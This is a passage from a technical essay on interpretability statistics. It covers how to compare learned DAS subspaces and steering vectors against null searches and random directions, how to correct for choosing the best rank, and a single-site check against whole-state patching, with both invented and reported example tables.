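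It's simpler to let the parameter count grow and give the null search the same freedom at every rank. The gap between the curves is then a fair comparison, although the slope of either curve mixes the effects of rank and parameter count. When an experiment aligns several variables at once in the framework that Grant and colleagues use, giving one variable more dimensions takes them from another subspace, because the sizes of all the subspaces, including the one left over, add up to the width.

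### Four invented patterns

The numbers in this table are invented. Each cell gives the change in log odds at ranks 1, 8 and 64.

| Pattern | Training | Held-out | Null | Whole-state effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1, 3.6, 3.9 | 2.9, 3.3, 3.4 | 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 | 4.0 |
| B | 5.2, 5.9, 6.1 | 5.0, 5.6, 5.7 | 4.7, 5.5, 5.7 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.5, 2.4, 5.8 | 0.3, 1.6, 3.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 4.0 |
| D | 2.6, 2.9, 3.0 | 2.5, 2.7, 2.7 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1 |

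Pattern A is good evidence for a variable that needs few dimensions. The effect exceeds the null by 2.5 at rank one and stays below the whole-state effect. But if the changed activations lay far outside the natural range, A would show only that the network responds to this direction, which it might never use on ordinary inputs.

In this experiment, pattern B gives no evidence of a mechanism, even though its curve is the highest and rises earliest, which would commonly be taken as the best result. The null search does almost as well at every rank, and both exceed the whole-state effect. The network may still have a mechanism here.

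In pattern C, almost nothing happens at rank one, but the gap grows to 2.7 by rank 64, as it might for a variable with many values. Rejecting the pattern because of the rank-one result, as is common, would miss this possibility. Overfitting grows too, and at rank 64 the training effect is nearly twice the held-out effect. A real effect can occur alongside overfitting, so this difference isn't enough to dismiss the result.

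In pattern D, the real search clearly beats the null, but whole-state patching has almost no effect. This may be because the trained direction acts through a route that the network doesn't use on these inputs, or because two parts of the activation both carry the variable and cancel each other out. The curves can't show which explanation is right.

### Choosing the dose is part of the search

Running the sweep and then reporting the rank with the widest gap is another choice that favours a large effect. If results at five doses were independent and each had a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, at least one would look significant 23% of the time. Results at neighbouring doses are usually correlated, so the true figure is lower, but seldom as low as 5%.

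To correct for this, each null run has to get the same choice:

1. Run the null search N times, each time over the whole range of doses.
2. At each dose, average the effects of all N + 1 runs, including the real one.
3. For every run, find the largest amount by which its effect exceeds that average at any dose.
4. Count the null runs whose largest excess is at least as big as the real run's, add one, and divide by N + 1.

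With N null runs, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(N + 1). Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 null runs, and with exactly 19 the real run must beat all of them. If there are five doses, 19 null runs require 95 null searches. If the spread between null runs varies a lot with the dose, dividing each excess by the spread at that dose keeps the noisiest dose from dominating the result.

Huang and colleagues choose the rank on a validation set, which keeps the choice from overfitting the test examples. But a search may still have found an unusually effective artificial direction at one rank, and that direction will work on the validation and test examples alike. Measuring how often this happens requires null searches that also choose their own best rank.

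Boundless DAS and the method in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* learn the rank during training, so the null search has to learn its rank the same way.

### Reporting only the margin

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, apply part of this correction to a steering vector. They study how language models keep facts about different contexts apart, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They tested whether a steering vector could switch Qwen2.5-3B between the two colours by comparing it with 20 random directions of the same norm. They tried the same set of strengths for the steering vector and each random direction, and kept the best strength for each.

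The steering vector changed the answer in 48% of cases. Random directions changed it in 40% of cases on average, with a range of 16 to 58%, so the vector did no better than random directions can. A single random direction would have been a poor control, since the rates for three of them at one layer ranged from 2 to 57%.

They then trained DAS subspaces to make the model give the painting's colour, and treated only the margin over a baseline as evidence.

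| Intervention | Answers changed, held-out | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 58.3% | – |
| Difference of means | 58.3% | 0 |
| DAS, rank 1 | 88.3% | 30.0 points |
| DAS, rank 2 | 96.7% | 38.4 points |
| DAS, rank 4, 8 or 16 | 100% | 41.7 points |

Over three seeds, DAS at rank one averaged 96% and random directions averaged 56%. The difference of means seems to work more than half the time by its raw score, but its margin over random directions is zero. Steele and colleagues attribute the high baseline to leakage, because their swap at full strength carries the painting's colour through any direction.

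The random direction involves no training, so the margin still doesn't measure the gap between a real search and a null search. The baseline also has rank one, while the learned subspaces have ranks up to 16. Because the score is capped at 100%, it can't show any growth in the effect beyond rank 4.

Their transfer test is stronger evidence. They trained a rank-8 subspace on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied it unchanged to others, such as beliefs or the past. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random rank-8 subspace and 1 is the effect on the kind of context used in training. The averages were 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B, all above the 0.7 threshold they had set in advance, but the lowest of the three seeds fell below it in Qwen and Falcon. In all these tests, the model has to give the colour of an object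 in sentences of similar form, so an artificial link might transfer too. Training the same subspace to produce arbitrary words, then testing whether that transfers, would settle this.

### Three steps for a single site

A null curve describes what the search can do in general, but not how much information the network itself passes on from a particular place. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check that compares the two effects there:

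1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same place, with a confidence interval. Inside the network, also measure what the place adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger figure.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval of the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the training objective chose, and don't take it as stronger evidence about the place.
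3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the place.

They also recommend repeating the intervention with attention held fixed, to measure how much of the effect passes through attention. The table shows results of the check for a movie review that contains "sweet" and "cherished". Effects are in multiples of T, the total effect of switching the input. The last row comes from a different sentence, which ends in "I felt very".

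| Place | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 12% |

At "sweet", the network itself passes on at least as much as the learned direction does. The ratio of 0.62 doesn't count against DAS, because the reference can include an effect that appears only when two parts of the sentence change together. At "very", the learned direction produces half the total effect, although patching the whole state there has no detectable effect. Attention explains little of the learned direction's effect at "very".

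The check should use log odds, because accuracy hides most of the difference between the effects of DAS and whole-state patching. At the readout, median accuracy ranged across models from 0.96 to 1.00 for DAS and from 0.93 to 0.97 for whole-state patching.

The check takes at most five runs of the patched model for each pair of test inputs, and no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz provide a library for it called OwnEffect. The check needs far less compute than a null curve, but it can't replace one. It compares only sizes, so the dormant pathway in Makelov and colleagues' example network would pass. It also relies on swapping activations between two inputs, so it gives no direct reference for steering vectors or weight updates.
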